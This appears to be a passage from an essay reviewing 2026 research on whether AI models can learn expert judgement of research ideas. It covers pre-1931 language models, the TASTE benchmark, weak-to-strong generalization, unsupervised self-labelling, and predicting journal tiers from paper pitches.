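Combining what different experts know is harder, because no single expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born. To say where the company's founder was born, a model has to join the two facts. This requires that the experts' knowledge fit into a shared structure and that the training data contain enough examples of facts being joined. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both halves. The model knew the separate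 facts almost perfectly, but it scored 34% on questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%.

Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised its accuracy from 34% to over 60%. Once the model has written the founder's name, some expert could have answered the remaining question, so routing is enough. Current models routinely write out intermediate steps, so the 60% figure is a better guide to them than the 34%, though the model in this experiment was far smaller.

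Abreu and colleagues acknowledge a fourth possibility that their framework leaves out, which they call skill discovery.

### Errors that follow a rule

The theory assumes that a model faithfully copies its text, but real networks have to generalise. True statements fit together, which might make them easier to learn than false ones. If so, training could filter out some errors without a vote. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small networks on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each network's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A network that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

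A network of 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when a single wrong rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. The second score was 49.3% on problems where both solutions were the same length. When the networks had to solve problems themselves, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on consistent errors got 35.5%.

When the errors were consistent, the network's preference depended mostly on how often each answer appeared. It preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the wrong rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

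However, the smaller networks showed no preference for correct solutions on the main dataset. Networks also somewhat preferred correct solutions to one consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. The two experiments meant to show that networks favour whatever is easier to compress did not show it, so it is still unclear why networks prefer correct solutions to random errors. The contrast between random and consistent errors did hold in networks of up to 3 billion parameters, but Krestnikov makes no claims about the much larger commercial models.

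Professional prejudices, such as favoring applicants who already have data, are often consistent, so training may do little to filter them out.

### What carries over to judgement

Averaging should help a good deal in peer review, because individual reviewers are inconsistent. At a reliability of 0.25, which is in the usual range for a single reviewer, one reviewer's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the average scores of a very large panel. A model that learned to predict that average would be far more consistent than any single reviewer, even if it had no insight that the reviewers lacked. But it would also reproduce any preferences the reviewers shared, and users might easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

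Routing depends on people writing mostly about what they judge well. That is plausible for the factual parts of medicine or law, where training and licensing keep most outsiders from practising. It is much less plausible for predictions about which research will succeed, where the people who write the most may be the most confident rather than the most accurate.

Combining different experts' knowledge looks more promising for policy. A decision about a vaccination programme might depend on an epidemiologist's estimate of how the disease spreads, an economist's estimate of the costs and a lawyer's view of what the government can require. There may be no one who knows all three, but a model that reasons in writing can put them together. It still has to weigh them against each other, and its training text may contain no good example of how to do that.

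Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a useful way to identify fields where nobody has the answer. Reynolds argues that human text carries the effects of past corrections. Over many years, doctors adjusted what they meant by "fever" as thermometers, calibration standards and patient records exposed their errors, and a model that reads about fever inherits the result. After training, though, a new error can't correct the model unless a current source, such as a search tool or a measurement, supplies the evidence. Reynolds expects this inheritance to be weakest where the consequences of error are delayed or spread thinly, as in frontier science.

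The argument is philosophical, with proposed tests but no results. Still, it suggests a practical check before trusting a text-trained model in some field, which is whether anyone found out and wrote it down when people in that field judged badly. Someone usually does when a doctor misses a fracture, but almost never when a funder wrongly rejects a grant application.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a stronger claim about science. Zahavy accepts that a language model might have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have come up with the assumptions. They couldn't be deduced, because they were the premises, and there was too little data to find them as a pattern. Coming up with them required abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models have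 no mechanism for it.

The history supports the point that Einstein didn't just spot a pattern in a large set of measurements. That doesn't mean a network trained to predict text can only spot patterns, since predicting text well may require other abilities, as Yudkowsky argues. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT called this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it still drew on ideas already in the literature. The result counts against the claim that language models can't form new concepts. It doesn't show that training on human text alone is enough, because the example comes from mathematics, where proofs can be checked, and leading models have had a great deal of other training.

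### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

One way to test judgement without waiting for results is to use old decisions whose outcomes are known, but ordinary models have usually read about those outcomes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters saw two rival explanations from a scientific episode, such as Einstein's account and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the names were visible. When the researchers disguised the names, it was right in 48%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer.

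Recall can't be the whole explanation. Two of the five episodes were invented for the experiment, so the model couldn't have remembered them, yet it was right 83% of the time on the named versions. The names themselves must have contained clues. In the Einstein episode, the model was right every time even with the names disguised, either because it recognised the physics or because it judged correctly, and five episodes are too few to tell which.

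A cleaner approach is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such projects. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024 and was built to stop financial forecasts from using knowledge of the future. Ranke-4B has versions that end at dates between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

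Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured the surprisal of the text in bits per byte. (One extra bit per byte means the model gave each byte, on average, half the probability.) Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise for their own model, TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events. For an ordinary modern model, surprisal was about the same for events of every period.

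These results show that the cutoffs mostly work. They are weak evidence about foresight, because both sets contain only events that happened. The moon landing could score as surprising either because the model's training data made it seem unlikely or because the data lacked the vocabulary. A test of judgement would compare the moon landing with something that seemed equally plausible in 1930 but never happened.

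Other tests check whether a model can make discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed. It once generated the claim that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it couldn't develop it further.

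We can't conclude much from the failure. Luo and colleagues gave several of these models difficult school science questions, most with four options. Hla's base model scored 23.9%, no better than guessing, talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Some of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1900, but a model this weak wouldn't have found relativity whatever it had read. Part of the weakness comes from poor scans of old books. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by hand, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

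The successes also call for caution, because some of these models learned from more than old text. According to the documentation for one version of Hla's model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, and the training sequence ends with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. So the remark about pulses of light may not have come from nineteenth-century text alone. Talkie picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or from introductions that later editors added to old books. Its developers also used modern Claude models to grade its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and let their model learn only from answers made up of words in the original pre-1913 passages, apart from a short list of common function words.

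The most convincing evidence that models can learn beyond their training text is modest. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked (a measure called coverage, or pass@100). These models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. One model, shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No text from before 1931 contains that program, but many texts from the period explain how to undo an addition.

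*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests also testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no historical text could leak the answer. It argues that if AI succeeded both there and in historical tests but still made no comparable advances in real physics, the AI's limitations wouldn't be the only explanation, because the remaining laws might be too complex or too hard to test.

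A more direct test of judgement would be to have a dated model rank the lines of research open in 1930. Their outcomes are now known, including those of some options that today's records would miss, because ideas that one university turned down were sometimes pursued at another. Comparing the model's ranking with what scientists of the time thought promising would show whether it had merely absorbed their consensus. Talkie is probably too weak for this, but in April 2026 its developers estimated that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

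## Training on a small number of expert judgements

Published text is full of opinions about research, but it rarely records which of two proposals an expert would choose. Developers can pay experts to compare proposals, then train a model on their answers, called labels. Experts' time is expensive and their answers often conflict, so these datasets stay small. How much a dataset helps depends on how reliable its labels are and whether a model can learn to judge better than the experts who supplied them.

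### Collecting labels worth having

TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety research proposals, shows how much work it takes to collect expert judgements. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5, and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

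To see whether the labels were any good, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had read the same proposals but hadn't joined the conversation. Two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. The comparison gave these agreement rates, where 50% is what coin flips would produce:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
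|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after the discussions, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement among strongly confident judgements rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance, since there were only about 70 such comparisons at each stage. The gap between strong and medium confidence after discussion is harder to attribute to chance. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and before the discussions it was also a poor guide to agreement among these researchers. Talking to a colleague seems to have helped them learn when to be confident.

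Averaging two opinions is easier than discussing them, but it didn't have the same effect. When Baig and colleagues averaged the first scores of strongly confident researchers with those of their partners, agreement was 57%. The discussion transcripts suggest that this is because discussion can correct mistakes that averaging only halves. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work.

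In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed because they made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Neither kind of disagreement was a mistake. An experiment might settle a disagreement about predictions, but evidence won't settle one about how to weigh the criteria. A developer who merges everyone's labels trains the model on a compromise that may not match any expert's view.

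The final benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart. Too few pairs within single questions met this standard, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on an estimated 77% of these, though choosing at random which pairs to drop would have given between 70% and 82%. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

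These numbers measure agreement with one person's label for each pair, and two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the label. A model that scored 100% on TASTE would therefore be very good at predicting the choices of a small group, including some that their colleagues would reject.

The work was also slow. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 questions, for a total of 90 hours, or about one hour of expert time for each pair in the benchmark. Each researcher still spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and a commenter on the summary by Baig and colleagues doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

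Skipping discussion and confidence ratings can produce misleading results. In another round, which omitted both, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this apparent tie mostly to noise, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time.

Strict filtering makes the labels more reliable by keeping only clear choices, but it leaves the model no close ones to learn from. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that a model trained on comparisons generalises well only if it learns large score differences between the options and its training pairs cover the kinds of comparison it will face later. Its experiments with four public datasets support this.

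Other teams have chosen to cover more items rather than collect more opinions on each. Epoch AI describes LMCA, a dataset from the safety organisation Redwood Research, as containing 1,461 arguments about contested subjects such as philosophy and decision theory. Experts supplied 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 of the arguments have only one. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other benchmarks to test reasoning in fields that lack practical feedback. Collecting one rating per argument is reasonable when averaging over many items, but it doesn't show which arguments the experts would disagree about.

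### How models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, with 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other 18 scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range guessing could produce. The average was 52%.

Fable 5's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because its score is the highest of 19 noisy scores. If 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%. The effect of effort is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. More effort also raised its score from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it rated one proposal at a time. When Baig and colleagues left out every pair containing any of the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62%, compared with 70% for researchers.

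Small changes to the instructions changed the models' ranking. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's choice. When the models were told to give their own preference instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worse. But much of this change occurred because the models gave inconsistent answers even when the order stayed the same. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the order moved the probability by 24 points, while asking again in the same order moved it by 19.

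Models also gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered the question that had prompted them. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were to judge the proposals themselves and not how well they answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which answered it better. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same question. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that training a model to be helpful can interfere with its judgement.

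Showing models examples of the researchers' past ratings had mixed results. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This can help predict that researcher's ratings, but is a poor substitute for understanding why one project is better than another.

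Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices, but almost none with the models' own choices, which followed their judgements of importance. Those judgements predicted the researchers' choices poorly. This suggests that the models could recognise novelty but gave it too little weight. If so, a few expert labels might improve a model's judgement a good deal, because they would only have to correct the relative weight it gives to novelty and importance.

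A commenter objected that the people had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. In a reply posted with the summary by Baig and colleagues, a member of the team said that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from an imitation discussion, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. That seems right, since individual researchers barely agreed with each other before they talked.

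The newest model in these results, Opus 5, came out in July 2026. Later models have done better, but on tests of a different skill, designing studies. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, reaching the same result with less than half the computing. In November, Hall and Myers (2026) reported in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. TASTE is closer to a test of choosing problems worth the effort, which may be quite a separate skill from designing experiments for a given problem.

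*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces TASTE-Bench, which is separate from TASTE despite the similar name and tests choices made during long research and engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right option whichever of the two is shown first. A model guessing at random each time would score 25%, so 59.7% is a much better result than 60% on TASTE.

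### Learning one researcher's taste

Since experts partly disagree about priorities, some researchers train a separate model for each expert. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. For each rater, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the ratings for 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80, using pairs of ideas that the rater had scored differently.

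| Whose ratings trained the model | Accuracy in predicting PhD 1 | Accuracy in predicting PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 77% | 75% |
| PhD 2 | 75% | 80% |
| Three AI models, separately | 54–67% | 46–62% |

The two people's ratings were almost interchangeable, so most of what the models learned was taste that the researchers shared. Ratings from AI models were much worse substitutes, which is a problem for developers hoping to replace expensive experts with cheap AI labels. However, the scores may be high partly because the five ideas for each request came from five AI models of very different ability, and telling a weak model's idea from a strong one's is easier than choosing between two good proposals.

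Gu and colleagues then trained a small model to generate ideas that the taste models would score highly. PhD 1 preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30, but either result could be due to chance.

Few experts will rate 2,000 ideas. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum-computing researchers. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, without reference to who is asking. It then learns how much each researcher cares about each criterion. In its simplest form, it predicts a preference for proposal A over proposal B when

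*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ > 0,

where each *x* is A's score on a criterion minus B's, and each *w* is the weight that the researcher gives to that criterion.

Suppose A scores two points higher than B on novelty, one point lower on generality, and the same on everything else. A researcher who weights both criteria equally prefers A, because 2 − 1 is positive. A researcher who weights generality three times as heavily as novelty prefers B, because 2 − 3 is negative. The system starts with weights learned from a wider population and adjusts them as the researcher makes choices. It can also add rules for particular circumstances if they improve its predictions of comparisons that weren't used for fitting.

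Fan and colleagues report that this captured sharply different tastes, including opposite choices between the same two proposals. Fifteen labels can be enough because the model doesn't have to learn what novelty is from them. But this also means the labels can't correct a mistake in the novelty score itself. If the system wrongly scores the small-language project as routine, changing the weight on novelty won't help the project.

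### Training a strong model on weaker labels

A model that predicted an expert perfectly would be only as good as the expert. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn from labels that are worse than its own potential judgement. In 2023 no model was clearly better than experts at most tasks, so they used a small model in place of the human expert. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision.

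They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, and the large model does so 80% of the time when trained on correct answers. If the large model is instead trained on the small model's labels and also scores 60%, it has recovered none of the gap. If it scores 66%, it has recovered (66 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 30% of the gap.

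On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The idea is that GPT-4 can already do the tasks after pre-training, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues raised the share to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training loss that rewards GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels.

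Results on human preferences were much worse. On the data OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, 10% would mean a score of 62%. This figure is more relevant because choosing which of two answers people prefer is closer to judging proposals than most of the language tasks are. Even this figure may overstate what the method can do for judgement, because the correct answers in this dataset were human preferences.

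Burns and colleagues also tried training in steps, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one. This helped with chess puzzles, where students did well only when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but it made no difference on the preference data. They presented their methods as evidence that progress was possible, not as techniques ready for use.

A later paper, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), tests whether the gains last when the task changes. It trains preference models on weaker models' labels and evaluates them on preferences unlike those in the training data. As the title suggests, a student model may beat its supervisor on familiar comparisons and still do badly on new ones. Training a model on safety proposals, for instance, may not make it better at judging medical ones. In the discussion of the summary by Baig and colleagues, a member of the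 TASTE team similarly argued that models would already be much stronger if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over easily to others.

### Learning from easy cases

Another way to get more from scarce experts is to ask them only questions they can answer reliably. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, tested whether models that learn from easy questions can answer harder ones. A model shown ten science questions for eight-year-olds did almost as well on college questions as one shown ten college questions. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training on high-school questions worked as well as training on college questions.

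Hase found that a model trained on easy questions can even do better on hard questions than a model trained on hard ones, if hard questions cost twice as much to label and have twice as many wrong labels. TASTE's filter similarly keeps only the choices that a researcher found clear.

The method works when easy and hard cases call for the same kind of answer. School and college physics questions both have correct answers, and the model has probably already read the relevant physics. Easy and hard grant applications may call for different kinds of judgement. Reviewers agree well on poor applications, often because the methods are flawed or the plan is unrealistic. Training on those cases should help a model spot flawed methods. It may do little to help the model choose between two sound applications that differ in ambition, or between the small-language project and its safer rival, because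 that choice depends on considerations that the easy cases never test.

### Doing without labels

If a model already understands a task from pre-training, human labels might not be needed at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data by searching for the answers that fit together best. They scored a complete set of labels as

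*U* = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each label given all the others, and *α* sets its weight. An example of a contradiction is labelling A as better than B and also B as better than A. Without the contradiction term, the method can score well by giving every example the same label, because each label is then easy to predict from the others.

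The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early guess. The model then trains on the labels the search found.

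| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% (correct answers) | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct answers) | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% (correct answers) | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human preferences) | 68.0% |

The third task is the most relevant to the argument about a cap. People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, and the model did far better without seeing any correct answers. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so both were scored against the facts. On the last task, the model beat one trained on individual people's preferences. But that test used a majority vote among four people as the correct answer, so it could only show that the model was better at finding the human consensus.

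Wen and colleagues then used the method to help train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the grading, so this comparison partly measures agreement between the company's own systems.

Searching for consistent labels can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but it can't add any. In one test, Wen and colleagues decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing it had learned about good poems involved the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pre-trained model already closely approximates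 the process that produces the right answers.

The risk for a funder is that a model will favour the kind of proposal reviewers have usually rewarded, because that may be the most coherent standard in its training text. A few expert labels might then be most useful to indicate a different standard, such as whether a project would open up a neglected field. The model could apply that standard using what it already knows.

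### Copying the labeller's mistakes

The main objection is that training on someone's labels rewards a model for predicting that person's labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the preference data, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about five percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

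There is good evidence that student models don't copy all of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Rewarding the student's confidence reduced the copying further. Students also outperformed their supervisors by more when the mistakes were harder to imitate. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that networks learn correct solutions more readily than random errors, but not more readily than errors that follow a rule.

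Human mistakes may be among the easiest for a language model to imitate. A larger model has had little reason to learn a small model's errors, which seem fairly arbitrary. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, and can probably predict that reviewers will favour an applicant who already has data. Burns and colleagues list this as an important difference between their experiment and the real problem. Rewarding confidence might not help either, because it would only strengthen the same preference in a model that had already learned it from its training text.

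Developers can test whether a model has copied its labeller's errors by looking separately at cases the labeller got wrong, as Burns and colleagues did. A funder could collect applications that its reviewers rejected but that got funding elsewhere, and test whether a model trained on the reviewers' labels can tell those that succeeded from those that failed. If it can't, it has probably learned to predict the reviewers without learning to improve on them.

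## Training on the records institutions keep

Paying experts to compare proposals is slow, but journals, funders and courts have been making similar choices for decades, and many publish the results. Institutional traces are records of what these institutions selected, such as which journal published which paper. A developer can collect thousands of them very cheaply. Gong and colleagues argue that they also contain a field's shared judgement, which no single reviewer has or could write down.

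Peer reviewers agree only a little more often than chance would predict, but a preference too faint to see in one person's decisions can be clear in the whole record. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of papers that challenge an accepted theory and 20% of comparable papers that don't. In a sample of ten papers of each kind, the difference between the two acceptance rates has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so nobody could detect the preference. With a thousand of each kind, the standard error is about 2 points and the preference is obvious. A model trained on the full record could learn it, even if every decision was noisy and none of the reviewers knew they had the preference.

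Where a paper ends up also reflects more opinions than a single review does. Authors choose where to submit, editors reject some papers without review, referees read the rest, and rejected papers often move on to another journal. But like a majority vote, pooling these opinions can't remove errors that a whole field shares, such as undervaluing research on small languages.

### Guessing the journal from the idea

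Gong and colleagues tested this in eight social sciences. They had a language model condense each published paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, giving the research question and the theory behind it. They say the pitches leave out methods, results and authors' names, but both examples in their supplement mention the study design, such as a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each pitch got the tier of its paper's journal.

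The researchers then fine-tuned several small models, which means they trained existing models a little further. Each training example was a pitch followed by its one-word tier, and each field had between 2,094 and 5,593 examples. They tested the models on 200 new pitches per field (120 in management), split equally among the tiers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Best tuned model | Best untuned model |
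|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Every tuned model beat its untuned version in every field, by an average of 35 percentage points. Tuning GPT-4.1-nano, one of the models, cost about $10 per field.

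In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. Individually they picked the right tier 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a vote among 174 junior researchers. Eleven leading AI models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%. The best tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, reached 59.2%.

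That is a big lead over the editors, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The model was trained on 4,479 graded examples, while the editors worked only from written criteria. The editors were also asked to rate how good each idea was, but their rating counted as wrong whenever it differed from the journal's tier, even if they had correctly spotted a weak idea in a top journal.

The editors' vote was also small, with about three ratings per pitch, and 31 of the 120 pitches tied and didn't count. When Gong and colleagues cut the junior panel to the same size, its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 36.1%, so a larger panel of editors would probably have scored somewhat higher. The editors knew things the models didn't. On the 89 pitches without a tie, the editors were right on 13 that a pair of tuned models working together got wrong, while the pair was right on 32 that the editors got wrong.

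### Where the tier boundaries lie

Some of the gap may have little to do with recognising good ideas. Suppose a judge can always tell which of two papers is better but has higher standards than the journals do. It calls exceptional papers "strong", strong papers "fair", and all the rest "limited". This judge would score only 25%, the same as guessing, because it labels only the limited papers correctly.

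Many of the untuned models had this kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used "limited". The editors also disagreed about the boundaries between tiers. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.047), but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others (0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses).

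Asking which of two pitches is better avoids the problem, because the answer doesn't depend on where the boundaries are. Gong and colleagues ran this test on 300 pairs of management pitches with a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Judge | Picks the right tier | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untuned | 38.8% | 77.3% |
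| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

On tiers, the tuned model covered 40% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and Gemini covered 18%. On pairs, they covered 69% and 55%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on pairs before any tuning, so the training raised its score by about 8 points. That gain is unlikely to be luck and may well be worth the roughly $200 the tuning cost, but it is much smaller than the tier results suggest. The untuned models could already tell better pitches from worse ones fairly well, and much of what the training taught was probably where each field sets the boundaries between tiers. Gong and colleagues report no pairwise scores for the editors, who might also have done much better on pairs.

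Untuned models do seem to be weak at judging originality and significance, though. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the study of finance and accounting papers, had GPT-4o referee 276 papers from leading finance meetings. Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. The model's ratings of correctness and clarity accounted for this predictive power. Its ratings of originality and significance predicted nothing, even after it had read a guide for referees on how much importance matters, and GPT-5 had the same weakness.

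A pitch that omits the results and most of the original writing leaves a model little to rate except originality and significance, so this may partly explain the untuned models' low scores on tiers. Their better scores on pairs don't contradict it, because half of the management pairs were at least two tiers apart, while the finance papers had all been good enough for a leading meeting.

### Whether the topic gives the tier away

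A model could also learn which subjects appear in which journals without judging the ideas. In psychology, for example, the "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and *Psychology of Women Quarterly*, and the "limited" tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and *Ecopsychology*. Two of the four "exceptional" journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research. A model that learned to answer "fair" for happiness and "limited" for religion would get many papers right, and the tuned models did best in psychology.

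The errors in economics fit this explanation. The best tuned model's "fair" answers were right 97% of the time and its "limited" answers 91%. A model judging quality alone should often confuse these neighbouring tiers, but they contain journals whose subjects are easy to recognise, such as the *Journal of Economic History*, *Agricultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*. The five "exceptional" journals publish on all of economics, and the model's "exceptional" answers were right only 64% of the time. Its "strong" answers were right 48% of the time.

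Gong and colleagues argue against surface cues as an explanation because untuned models, which have probably read about journal rankings, scored close to chance. This isn't convincing, because nobody had told those models which journals belonged to which tier. When the researchers listed journals in the instructions, the models matched pitches to them by topic and style. The researchers treated that as a leak and excluded it from their main comparison.

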